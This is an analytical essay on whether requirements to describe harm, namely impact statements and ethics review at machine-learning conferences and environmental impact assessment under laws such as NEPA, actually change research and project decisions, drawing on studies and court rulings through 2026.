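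### Harms that researchers notice but do not report

Researchers can think of a harm and still leave it out of a statement. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2025), Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers in the summer of 2023 who worked, or had worked for a long time, at technology companies. Wortman Vaughan had been one of the NeurIPS chairs who introduced the checklist. One junior researcher was developing a program that swaps faces in images and worried that people, especially users under 18, would misuse it. The researcher kept quiet because the manager was so excited and the researcher didn't want to be "a buzz killer". Another participant said that layoffs among AI ethics researchers had discouraged people from telling their managers about possible harms.

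These researchers could imagine a harm without help. A requirement might have given the junior researcher an excuse to bring it up, since the paper would have needed an impact statement. But the researchers might equally have left the harm out of the statement because their managers could read it.

Barnett and colleagues suspect something similar in music. Of the 29 ISMIR papers that discussed possible harms on the optional page, 13 mentioned copyright infringement. They also examined 25 prominent papers on AI systems that generate music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Only two of the 25 mentioned copyright infringement, though the other 23 teams had very likely thought about it. The creators of one system, Moûsai, had clearly considered the issue, but they used their ethics statement to defend their collection of about 50,000 songs from Spotify as legal.

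In other cases, industry researchers knew too little to predict much. Several told Deng and colleagues that they did not know whether or how a product team would use their work, in one case because of non-disclosure agreements between teams at the same company. Many concluded that the product team should assess harm instead. Participants who had little contact with product teams tended to see no need for any assessment.

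All but two of the 25 also misunderstood the question, confusing the effects of research on society with research integrity or the welfare of people who take part in studies. When asked how their team had assessed negative impacts, one participant described protecting the privacy of the team's research subjects. Someone with this misunderstanding could write an impact statement in good faith without considering anyone outside the study. Sixteen of the 25 said they began to think about the statement only when the paper's deadline was close.

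### Asking the same people again

Recent studies of checklists have much more data but the same difficulty. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analyzes 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, the first ACL meeting to publish them. Authors followed the ethical and societal items less than the others. ACL Rolling Review had hoped that publishing the answers would make authors think more carefully. Testing that would require comparing these answers with the unpublished ones from earlier years.

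*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 that came closer to a before-and-after comparison. Authors could upload a draft with its checklist, and the language model GPT-4 commented on each answer. Many had marked the question on societal impact "not applicable". Authors uploaded 40 papers a second time, including one whose first checklist was blank. For three of the other 39, they had changed their answer on societal impact from "not applicable" to "yes".

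Three papers out of 39 is a small effect, though some authors had presumably answered "yes" from the start and had nothing to change. Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the tool caused the changes. Every author also received feedback to improve at least eight of the 15 answers, which may have made any single comment easy to ignore. Over half of the justifications that authors revised at least doubled in length, but longer answers are weak evidence of thought, since Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors could get better marks from the tool by having AI rewrite their justifications.

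Two of the people Deng and colleagues interviewed provide a more encouraging example. One worked in computational biology and the other on virtual and augmented reality for a financial technology company. Both thought they didn't need to assess the impact of their work, and the only harms they mentioned came from malicious use. When they then went through a draft assessment form with the interviewer, both identified ways that people could misuse their work by accident. Requirements are meant to have this effect, but these two had an hour-long session with someone asking questions, which is very different from writing a required statement before a deadline.

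To measure the effect of a requirement properly, researchers would need to record which harms authors foresee, randomly assign some of them to write a statement, and then ask all of them again. None of these studies did this. The counts of statements also cover only published papers. They leave out any researcher who dropped a project because she did not want to describe its harms, so they could miss some of the requirement's largest effects.

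## Do ethics reviews at conferences change the research?

Ethics review has a better chance than an impact statement alone of changing what researchers do, because it doesn't rely only on authors to judge their own work. Outside readers can point out harms that the authors missed or left out, and their opinion can affect whether the conference accepts the paper.

### The path of a flagged paper

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, a post by the organisers Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), describes the procedure in unusual detail. Suppose someone submits a paper on making one person's voice sound like another's.

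1. A technical reviewer worries about impersonation and ticks a box on the review form. The reviewer can also choose areas of concern from a list, such as privacy or harmful applications.
2. Software assigns the paper to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise. NeurIPS had recruited 105 of them, many from outside machine learning.
3. The authors receive their technical reviews and scores, and can see that someone has flagged the paper.
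4. The ethics reviews arrive later, during the discussion period. The authors can reply to them but don't have to.
5. The area chair reads everything and decides. In a serious case the programme chairs and the ethics review chairs take over, and they can reject the paper or accept it on condition that the authors make certain changes.
6. If the acceptance is conditional, the organisers check the changes before publication. In all other cases, as Liu and colleagues point out, nobody checks whether the authors did what the ethics reviewers recommended.

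The first step in an ethics review, in which a reviewer flags a paper, has hardly changed. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces ICML's 2026 review form, on which the flag is optional. A reviewer who uses it selects the expertise needed and explains the concern.

When NeurIPS first tried ethics review in 2020, it told reviewers in its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) to score each paper independently of any ethical concern, and a concern went further only if the area chair shared it. Only papers with strong technical reviews then reached the 22 ethics reviewers. In 2021 the organisers sent every flagged paper to ethics review, including those with little chance of acceptance, because they wanted the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive".

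### How often ethics decided the outcome

In 2020 thirteen papers reached the ethics reviewers, about one submission in 700. According to the programme chairs' account, reproduced in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021), the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions. Some authors had to discuss risks and mitigations more clearly, and others had to change the work itself, for example by removing a problematic dataset. The blog's author wrote that he could not tell what criteria led to the four rejections because he had not seen the process.

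Sources disagree about whether NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020. Liu and colleagues write that it could not do so until 2021. But NeurIPS warned in its 2020 call for papers that a submission "may be rejected for ethical considerations" whatever its scientific quality, and the chairs gave the same reason for the four rejections. The confusion may come from a separate rule that a paper could not be rejected solely for a poor impact statement, which NeurIPS (2020) repeated in its answers to authors' questions.

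*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that some participants were still asking whether ethical issues alone could get a technically sound paper rejected.

Such rejections have been rare at other conferences too. At the 2021 meeting of the ACL's North American chapter (NAACL), reviewers and area chairs flagged about 150 papers (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, 2021). The organisers accepted seven of these conditionally and later rejected one of the seven. Most of the conditions required authors to clarify how they had handled human subjects or complied with websites' terms of service (NAACL, *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, 2021). ICLR (2023) reported 190 flagged papers and five conditional acceptances.

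| Conference | Papers | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 reviewed | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 flagged | 8 | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | About 150 flagged | 7 | 1 of those 7 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 flagged | 5 | None reported |

The first row looks much stricter because it leaves out flagged papers with weak technical reviews. In the other three rows, between 3% and 5% of flagged papers were given a condition or rejected on ethical grounds. For the rest of the flagged papers, ethics reviewers could only try to persuade the authors.

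### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues read all 96 ethics reviews that NeurIPS made public in 2021, which covered 50 papers. In 66.7% of the reviews the ethics reviewer asked the authors to add something to the paper, and in 6.3% to remove something. Liu and colleagues also sorted the recommendations by how much they demanded. In 51% of the reviews the reviewer wanted the authors to identify or discuss an ethical issue, and in 27.1% to do something towards mitigating it. (A single review could fall under several of these headings.)

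Even the 27.1% overstates how often reviewers asked for different research, because some of the mitigation they wanted was also a change to the paper's text. One reviewer wrote that a paper demonstrating an attack on private data would ideally include a defence, but that a fuller discussion of possible defences would be enough. Another told authors that they did not have to "fix" two ethical concerns if they could explain how those concerns affected the value of their model. A few requests went further. One reviewer wanted a team to drop its experiments on predicting whether a face is attractive, and another objected to a team's use of Tiny Images, a collection of photographs that its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

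Ethics reviewers see a project only after it is finished, and only through the authors' account. A security researcher interviewed for *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) doubted that a reviewer could tell whether research was done ethically, but added, "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up." Conferences can be strict about the write-up. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, required ethics sections for 2025 and rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing.

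In 14 of the 96 reviews, the ethics reviewer described the problem as belonging to a whole field, and sometimes gave that as a reason to let the paper through. One wrote that a single set of authors should not be blamed for using two questionable image datasets, since the datasets were reasonably well established. Many authors had made the same argument in their impact statements.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. The team that had used Tiny Images promised to replace it and explained that it had chosen the dataset only because an earlier paper had used it. Replacing a dataset is a real change to the research, and probably an easy one to make.

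Nearly all of these papers were accepted, however, and their authors had good reason to be agreeable. Bengio and colleagues counted 452 ethics reviews in total, including those of the 215 rejected papers that never became public. Authors replied to 140 of them. Excluding the public reviews, they replied to 84 of 356, or 24%, compared with 58% of the public ones. Some who didn't reply had already withdrawn their papers, and others could probably tell from their scores that a reply would not get their papers accepted.

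### A flag depends heavily on who reads the paper

NeurIPS committees mostly disagreed in 2021 about which papers to flag for ethics review, so it is unclear how often a flag identifies a real problem. The conference sent 882 papers to two separate committees as part of an experiment on the consistency of peer review. One set of committees flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced less than one match on average. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of a flag from the other.

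Ethics reviewers often disagreed with the people who had flagged the papers. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both ethics reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35% and disagreed with each other about another 26%, based on percentages reported by Bengio and colleagues. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them. Luccioni and colleagues report that 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers in 2022 had no apparent ethical issue.

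Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. In both years the organisers searched the submissions for words such as "surveillance" and found more papers that needed an ethics review.

### What authors did after a rejection

Most flagged papers are rejected or withdrawn, and their authors can submit them to another conference with new reviewers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) followed such papers to see whether the ethical concern had any lasting effect. The study used ICLR because it publishes every submission and review, including those of rejected papers.

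The team collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 papers with an ethics flag. The 2021 data contain no public flags, but the yearly count rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. To find later versions, the team searched a database of research papers for similar titles, abstracts and author names. The search produced 601 likely matches, and the team kept 446 after reading each pair.

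For each of the 446, the researchers found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They then put the paper into one of five categories:

| Category | What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observable change | Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | Claims, limitations or discussion of harm | 153 | 34% |
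| Procedures and methods | Both of the kinds of change below | 57 | 13% |
| Primarily procedures | Consent, oversight, or access to and release of data and models | 14 | 3% |
| Primarily methods | Data, models, evaluations or experimental design | 5 | 1% |

The last three categories add up to 76 papers, or 17%. Their authors had, for example, removed information that identified people, obtained consent or ethics board approval, or tested their systems for safety. In the other 83%, the method or procedure the reviewer objected to did not change. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they report no measure of how often they agreed. This omission matters most for distinguishing rhetorical changes from procedural ones, since a new paragraph about consent could describe something the authors had done before the review.

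To learn why authors changed so little, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length in their rebuttal, the written reply they make while reviewers can still raise their scores. Some made partial concessions, but several of these were missing from the later version. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to leverage, since a promise to restrict access to a dataset can win over a reviewer during the discussion period, but that reviewer has no further say after a rejection. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report how many of the 25 teams dropped a concession. Other authors had conceded nothing and treated the concern as a disagreement about the conventions of their discipline.

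Ethical criticism also competed with other criticism for researchers' attention. In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others wrote about technical matters. A team revising for the next deadline would naturally start with the complaints that several reviewers shared.

The researchers invited 25 authors to an interview and three accepted. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers". Another compared it to a coin flip, and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results nearly untouched. The third called it "an editorial process" and thought the main criticism was about presentation, but this author's team had also done a lot of new research, recruiting 5,000 participants to label its data again.

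### Does the 17% measure the effect of ethics review?

Nishi and colleagues conclude that authors rarely redirect their research because of a flag. The study has no comparison group of papers without flags, so the 17% could overestimate or underestimate the flags' effect. Researchers revise rejected papers anyway, and some of the 76 teams might have added a safety test for purely technical reasons. A better study would also count how many rejected ICLR papers with similar topics and scores but no flag made the same kinds of change. If 17% of those papers did too, the flags had no effect, but if only 2% did, they were fairly effective.

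Studies of ordinary peer review give a rough idea of what to expect, though their results vary widely. Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, summarise two. Of 101 papers that a dermatology journal rejected and other journals later published, 82% included at least one change the original reviewers had suggested. A chemistry journal rejected 1,021 papers, and 94% of them appeared elsewhere more or less unchanged.

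Authors are reluctant to redo research even when a reviewer can still block the paper. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* examines manuscripts that were eventually accepted. Authors made changes in response to 97% of comments about discussing limitations, but only 52% of the 31 comments that identified a problem with the methodology and 37% of the 43 that proposed other analyses. These are percentages of comments rather than papers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 17%, but they suggest that authors treat ethical criticism much like any criticism that would require new work.

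A flag also does not guarantee an ethics review. In 2023 ICLR gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and its ethics committee discussed at least 20 of the 190 flagged papers in detail. Many authors of rejected papers therefore probably received only a flag and a comment from one technical reviewer. Some of those flags would have been mistaken. The two ethics reviewers' verdicts suggest that 35% of flags at NeurIPS in 2021 were unfounded. If the same was true of the 446 flags, and none of the 76 changes came from that group, excluding the unfounded flags would raise the share that changed from 17% to 26%.

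The study also leaves out the 641 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Reviewers had the most leverage over these papers, and the organisers could insist on changes to them.

### The papers nobody could trace

Of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers, 1,411 have no known later version. Some authors may have abandoned the project because of the flag, which would be the largest change of all, and Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect it. The possible range is very wide:

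| Assumption about the 1,411 untraced papers | Papers that changed | Share of 1,857 |
|---|---|---|
| None changed | 76 | 4% |
| They changed as often as the traced papers | 316 | 17% |
| All changed or were abandoned over the concern | 1,487 | 80% |

Neither extreme is believable. Researchers give up on rejected papers for many reasons, and a low technical score is a more common one than an ethical objection. Other untraced papers were probably still being submitted elsewhere, since 1,100 of the flags came from the 2026 conference and those papers had had about a year at most to reappear. Rejected papers are also often hard to trace. Casnici and colleagues could trace only 40% of 456 manuscripts rejected by a journal of social simulation, even with far more time.

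But the search relied on similar titles and abstracts, so it was more likely to miss projects that had changed a great deal, and the true share could be higher than 17%. It would reach half only if about 850 of the 1,411 untraced teams (60%) had changed or dropped their research because of the concern. That seems unlikely, since so many flags come from a single reviewer.

Limited evidence suggests that authors are more likely to withdraw papers flagged for ethics review. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors withdrew 29% of flagged submissions, compared with 20% of all submissions. But the conference also accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% overall, so the flagged papers may simply have been weaker.

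These bounds apply to the number of papers that changed for any reason. The number that changed because of a flag could be zero, since all 76 teams might have made the same changes without one.

### When rewriting is enough

Nishi and colleagues don't count a narrower claim or a fuller account of limitations as a change to the research, but they accept that such revisions can be valuable. Suppose a team has built a program that detects skin cancer and tested it mostly on pale skin. After ethics reviewers flag the paper, the team keeps the program as it is but reports whom it was tested on and stops describing it as ready for clinics. A hospital that reads the new version has a good reason to run its own tests first, which makes patients safer even though the method is the same. If the team collected photographs without consent, rewriting the paper does much less for the people in them, because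 it doesn't undo what the researchers did.

Ethics reviewers most often ask authors to add text. An author who adds the missing discussion has done everything the reviewer wanted, but the change would count as mainly rhetorical in the study. If rhetorical changes are included, 229 of the 446 teams (51%) responded to the concern in some way.

The 217 papers with no relevant change are harder to defend. A paragraph on limitations takes an afternoon to write, so the work of running new experiments can't explain why these papers lack one. In some cases, the flag was mistaken or the paper already dealt with the problem. In others, the authors may have guessed that the next reviewers would not raise the problem, and the evidence from the two NeurIPS committees suggests they would usually have been right. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when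 they submit the paper elsewhere.

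## Has environmental impact assessment changed decisions?

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) usually comes earlier in a project than a conference's impact statement, and outsiders have more power to challenge it. So if making people describe harm changes what they do, the effect should be easier to find in EIA than in machine learning. Researchers have looked for it since the 1970s, mostly by asking the people involved.

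### What "effective" means

Barry Sadler, who led an international study of EIA in 1996, distinguished three kinds of effectiveness, which Bond, Pope and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Explaining the political nature of Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA)*. Later researchers added a fourth. For a new highway, the four kinds come down to these questions:

- Procedural: did the agency follow the required steps, such as publishing a draft and answering comments?
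- Transactive: was the result worth the time and money?
- Substantive: did the assessment achieve its aims, for example by moving the road away from a wetland?
- Normative: did it serve wider goals, such as sustainable development, or change what the engineers care about?

People who disagree about whether EIA works are often answering different questions on this list. *Environmental impact assessment: evidence-based policymaking in Brazil* (Hochstetler, 2017) found that businesses and activists there both called the system ineffective, businesses because it was slow and expensive and activists because it did not protect the environment. Brazil has some of the strongest procedures in Latin America, but neither group gave the country much credit for improving them.

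For a long time, few researchers studied whether EIA changes decisions. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, complained that most of the literature only checked procedure. *Evaluating EIA systems' effectiveness*, a later review of 64 studies published over 20 years, found more research on results than on process.

### What participants told researchers

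Cashmore and colleagues brought together 12 studies of how environmental impact assessment (EIA) had affected approvals and designs. Seven covered the UK, two covered the Netherlands, and none was limited to decisions under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Cashmore's conference slides, *Evaluating the effectiveness of EIA*, also include five of the 12 studies: Kobus and Lee (1993), Sadler (1996), ten Heuvelhof and Nauta (1997), Gwilliam (2002), and Wood and Jones's *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions* (1997).

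| Study | Evidence | Influence on the decision | Effect on the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobus and Lee, UK | 22 statements, 19 questionnaires, some telephone interviews | "Important" in 55%, "very important" in none | Minor changes in 47%, major in 11% |
| Sadler, international | 324 questionnaires | Very influential 23%, moderately 46% | Very influential 14%, moderately 42% |
| Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta, Netherlands | Over 600 telephone responses about 100 projects | Affected opinions in 68% | Affected the design in 52% |
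| Wood and Jones, UK | Documents and interviews for 40 decisions | Substantial or considerable 35%, some or moderate 26% | 68% of projects modified |
| Gwilliam, England and Wales | 58 questionnaires from planning officers | Large 28%, medium 46% | Not studied |

Cashmore and colleagues concluded that environmental impact assessment usually had a moderate influence on approvals, and that most of the design changes were "fine tuning" rather than a new location or a different kind of project.

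Wood and Jones give the most useful figures because they recorded when each project changed. Developers left 32% of the projects unchanged. They modified 31% only before the environmental impact statement (EIS) appeared, 16% only afterward, and the remaining 21% apparently at both stages. About half of the projects therefore changed before the public or the planning authority had a statement to read. The figures don't show how many of these changes the developers would have made anyway.

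Wood and Jones also asked planning officers what would have happened without an EIA. Officers thought the decision would have been reversed in only one case (3%). In 47% of cases, they thought the EIA had made no difference to the decision. In the other 50%, they thought the decision would have been the same but that the EIA had brought other benefits, such as information for setting conditions. The percentages fit 38 answers, which would make the groups one, 18 and 19.

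A 3% reversal rate can be consistent with "substantial" influence in 35% of cases, since officers can take an assessment very seriously and still approve the project. But Wood and Jones also found that where people credited EIA with more than a marginal influence, the officials' written reports on the application did not reflect it, which is another reason to doubt that influence.

### How much to trust the answers

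A study published by two Dutch ministries in 1994 shows how much the measured effect of EIA depends on the method. The researchers examined ten assessments and judged whether each had affected the approval decision. They found that EIA had been effective in two cases when they used only the project documents, four when they also reconstructed how the decision had been made, and six when they went by what the participants believed. The participants may have known about conversations that left no record, or they may have exaggerated.

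Opinions about EIA's influence also vary with people's roles in the process. In a 1996 study by the UK's Department of the Environment, 12 of 15 planning officers said EIA had much or some influence on decisions. Only about eight of the 22 people consulted on the projects agreed, and another eight said they didn't know.

Sadler's 324 respondents had an even clearer interest in the answer, since more than half belonged to the International Association for Impact Assessment, a professional body for people who work on EIA. Cashmore and colleagues quote Lars Emmelin's response to the common conclusion that EIA works fairly well but needs more resources, "what else would one expect an emerging profession to state?" Even so, Sadler's respondents were much less positive about specific results than about influence in general. While 69% thought EIA was very or moderately influential, only 16% said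 that it always prevented damage that would otherwise have occurred, and 18% that it always or often avoided irreversible changes.

Some of the 12 studies also overlap, so they provide fewer than 12 independent pieces of evidence. One includes the results of another, and a third covers a subset of Wood and Jones's cases.

Later work has not solved these problems. *Evaluating EIA systems' effectiveness* found that studies of substantive effects still relied heavily on surveys and interviews, and it identified a serious lack of methods for measuring EIA's direct effect on decisions. *The effectiveness of EIA as an instrument for environmental governance*, which reviews 25 years of practice in the Netherlands and the UK, notes that researchers have rarely investigated whether EIA raises environmental awareness or brings environmental values into decisions. Case studies avoid some of the problems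 with surveys, but they cover few projects. The Nordic research institute Nordregio studied five large projects and found that EIA had limited influence in three, a clear effect in one and an unclear role in the other.

A stronger test would compare projects just above an EIA threshold with similar ones just below it. Many EIA rules have such thresholds; the banks' Equator Principles, for example, apply only to projects above a set cost. Developers who shrink a project to avoid assessment would bias the comparison, but an unusual number of projects just below the threshold would itself show that the requirement had changed what people built.

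### Refusals and conditions

EIA can influence a project in three ways, most visibly at approval, when an authority refuses the project or attaches conditions to it.

Refusals are uncommon. When the Netherlands Commission for EIA surveyed 14 jurisdictions in 1996, six reported that they had rejected no projects on the basis of EIA, and the other eight put the share at 20% or less. But some refusals are important. *Environmental Impact Assessment: Challenges and Opportunities* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) describes a plan to dam the Liwu River in Taiwan, which would have destroyed a treasured landscape. The first assessment tried to give the lost scenery a numerical score, and opponents ridiculed it. After a second, independent assessment and a new look at the economics, the authorities stopped the dam and made the area a national park. The EIA contributed to this decision, as did the economic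 case and public anger.

Conditions on approval are much more common. In Sadler's survey, 72% of respondents thought EIA was very or moderately influential in setting them. An authority might approve a quarry, for example, but restrict its working hours. Such a condition helps only if someone enforces it, and Ortolano and Shepherd found that few EIA programmes required developers to carry out the mitigations they had proposed. New South Wales, Australia, was an exception because citizens could take a developer to court for breaking its promises.

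At this stage, the statement may matter less than the chance it gives people to object. Wood and Jones found that consultation influenced decisions slightly more than the EIA report did, and that officials paid most attention to major interest groups and local action groups. The planning officers in Gwilliam's study were wary of the reports because developers pay for them. Yet 67% of the officers thought EIA should have a large influence, and 28% said it did.

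### Changes made in advance

A developer who expects trouble may change the project before anyone else sees it, or may never propose it. Half of the projects Wood and Jones studied changed before publication, and many of them may be examples of such early changes. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that an effective EIA system deters the most damaging proposals, but proposals that were never made are hard to count.

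The low refusal rate is hard to interpret because it could mean either that a very strict system has deterred developers from proposing harmful projects or that officials in a very weak one approve everything. Distinguishing between these explanations would require developers' internal records, such as early drawings of routes and sites that they later dropped.

Where researchers can see the changes, most are mitigations. Ortolano and Shepherd rank four types, from most to least desirable:

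1. Drop the damaging part of the project.
2. Make the project smaller or redesign it.
3. Repair the damage afterward.
4. Create or buy a similar environment somewhere else.

Developers can do the last two without changing their original plan much. The first two are easier at the beginning, but many developers wait until they are fairly sure a project will get funding and approval before they pay for an assessment, which saves them from paying to assess projects that may never happen. As a result, the assessment often begins after someone has chosen the site and the type of project.

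The exceptions tend to have what Ortolano and two colleagues in 1987 called a "control mechanism", which forces the developer to take the assessment seriously. For example, an environmental agency might have the power to block a project with a poor assessment, or citizens might be able to block it in court. Even a control mechanism does not guarantee that a developer will think about harm early, because designs keep changing. One UK study found that in half of its cases the design changed after the EIA report came out, which can make the report's proposed mitigations obsolete.

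### Specialists inside and critics outside

EIA may also change an organisation gradually, and so affect projects in ways that cannot be traced to a particular statement. The political scientist Serge Taylor made this argument in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of how US agencies responded to NEPA. An agency has to hire environmental specialists to write its statements. Engineers can easily ignore these specialists if they have no outside support. But if outside groups can criticise a statement and sue, the specialists can warn the engineers that a bad design will cause trouble. The specialists' work also gives the outside groups more influence, because it provides information they could not easily obtain themselves.

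The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, fits this account. According to Ortolano and Shepherd, it set up environmental units in more than 35 offices during the 1970s and hired several hundred environmental professionals. Many worked on impact statements, but some learned to use internal politics to change or stop damaging proposals. The Corps also rewrote its planning procedures to give environmental quality more weight and to let citizens take part.

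Hydro-Québec, a Canadian electricity company, changed more slowly. In the late 1970s its environmental unit mostly wrote statements for projects that others had already planned. By the early 1990s the company had a vice-presidency for the environment and carried out assessments alongside the rest of its planning.

Neither case isolates the effect of EIA, because both organisations also faced strong public opposition, which might have forced them to change without any duty to write statements. Change at the Corps also had limits. It declined to use a procedure that a researcher had designed for it to assess the combined effects of many waterfront developments, partly because it did not want to interfere with local governments' control over land.

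In other countries, existing organisations successfully resisted EIA. Powerful development ministries in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos obstructed the EIA programme when the environmental agency tried to influence their decisions. In Kenya, similar opposition left the environmental unit able to promote assessments only for private industrial projects with no connection to the ministries. We would expect this from Taylor's argument, since specialists in these systems had few outside critics with the power to back them up.

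Several researchers believe this gradual influence is larger than EIA's direct effect on decisions. Cashmore and colleagues find the idea plausible but concede that it is extremely difficult to prove. They list some visible results in the UK, including 280 consultancies with EIA expertise and 472 local authorities with staff to handle it. These numbers show that EIA created a profession, but they give little evidence about whether that profession has made projects less harmful.

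### The case that assessment legitimises decisions

Sceptics such as Bond and colleagues argue that governments everywhere have adopted EIA because it helps development go ahead. Its goals are so vague that a powerful company can steer a decision and still claim that the process worked. On this view, an assessment mainly gives a project legitimacy, since the public is more likely to accept a road or mine if experts appear to have studied it carefully.

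In some cases, environmental impact assessment has had little chance to change decisions. Ortolano and Shepherd quote two researchers who observed that agencies often choose a project and its site first, and that the environmental impact statement (EIS) "is then drawn up to support those decisions." Governments have also avoided the process when it was inconvenient. In Australia between 1975 and 1985, the minister who proposed a project decided whether it needed a federal EIS, and only 4% of the significant proposals got one. In Brazil, officials exempted a highway from Rio de Janeiro's airport to the city centre, partly so that it would be ready for the UN's 1992 environment conference.

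Bond and colleagues' broader theory, that EIA serves free-market policies worldwide, has weaker support. They found only three relevant studies in their literature search, and they acknowledge that those could describe isolated corruption or have other explanations. The theory is also hard to test because they interpret apparent improvements in EIA as concessions that keep the existing system in place, so both bad and better practice could be taken to support it.

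Some assessments do change or stop projects, as in Taiwan, and a purely symbolic process would not have led the Corps' specialists to fight with its engineers. Legitimacy can also be a good result. A 1994 Dutch evaluation listed the legitimation of sound projects among the benefits of EIA, along with the withdrawal of unsound ones. A wind farm that has been through an honest assessment deserves more public trust than one that hasn't. The sceptics' complaint is strongest where assessment approves every project alike.

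A better objection comes from one of the three studies that Bond and colleagues discuss. India proposed replacing bans on some coastal development with management based on EIA studies. Fishworkers' organisations opposed the change because they expected companies to use it to build where they previously could not. Requiring an assessment is better than having no rule, but it can be weaker than a ban.

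### What US courts enforce

Under NEPA, a court can make an agency do an assessment properly but can't make it choose a less harmful project. The law's instruction to "use all practicable means" to protect the environment left some room for a different reading, and many legal scholars thought it created a duty to achieve results.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a permit for a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. An appeals court had ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan to mitigate the harm. The Supreme Court held that the statement had to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, but that NEPA did not oblige the agency to adopt a plan. The Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." It added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved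 the resort even if it expected to lose the entire local herd of mule deer.

Finishing an environmental review doesn't guarantee approval. Whether an agency may authorise a project generally depends on separate laws, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*.

A purely procedural duty can still change decisions because courts can enforce it. If an agency breaks it, a judge can cancel the approval or order work to stop until the agency corrects its statement. The agency may eventually approve the same project, but a delay of a year or two can cost the developer a lot of money. The threat of delay gives opponents bargaining power. It also encourages agencies to deal with objections before anyone sues and to write their statements defensively.

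### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Supreme Court weakened this pressure in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case was about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had cancelled the railway's approval because the EIS did not fully examine the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer substantially to an agency's choices about what an EIS covers and in how much detail.

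The Court also suggested that a flawed EIS need not always invalidate a project's approval. *Breaking the NEPA litigation doom loop*, by the US think tank Institute for Progress, discusses this point. Lower courts are not strictly bound by the remark because it was not necessary to decide the case. If they follow it, a developer could keep building even after the agency loses a lawsuit over its EIS.

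In December 2025, the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would go further. According to the Institute for Progress, a court that found a violation could only send the statement back for correction within 180 days, while the project continued. Critics objected that courts could not then hold agencies to account, even for an assessment that was fundamentally wrong.

The White House council also withdrew its common regulations, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law that lets developers pay 125% of a review's expected cost to have it done faster, with a one-year limit for an EIS.

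Congress then passed a different bill from the SPEED Act, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate approved it by 62 votes to 33 in November 2026 and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). President Donald Trump signed it into law on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

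Geman's *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (2026) reports that the act limits the scope and length of NEPA reviews and the duration of lawsuits. EconoTimes gives the review deadlines as one and two years, the same as Congress set in 2023. Opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

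Environmental groups told Congress that the act would dangerously weaken NEPA, and several tribal groups opposed it, but both renewable energy companies and the oil and gas industry supported it. Delay can also harm the environment if it holds up a solar farm or the power line needed to connect it. The act also makes it harder for the government to revoke permits, which Democrats wanted because the Trump administration had obstructed renewable projects.

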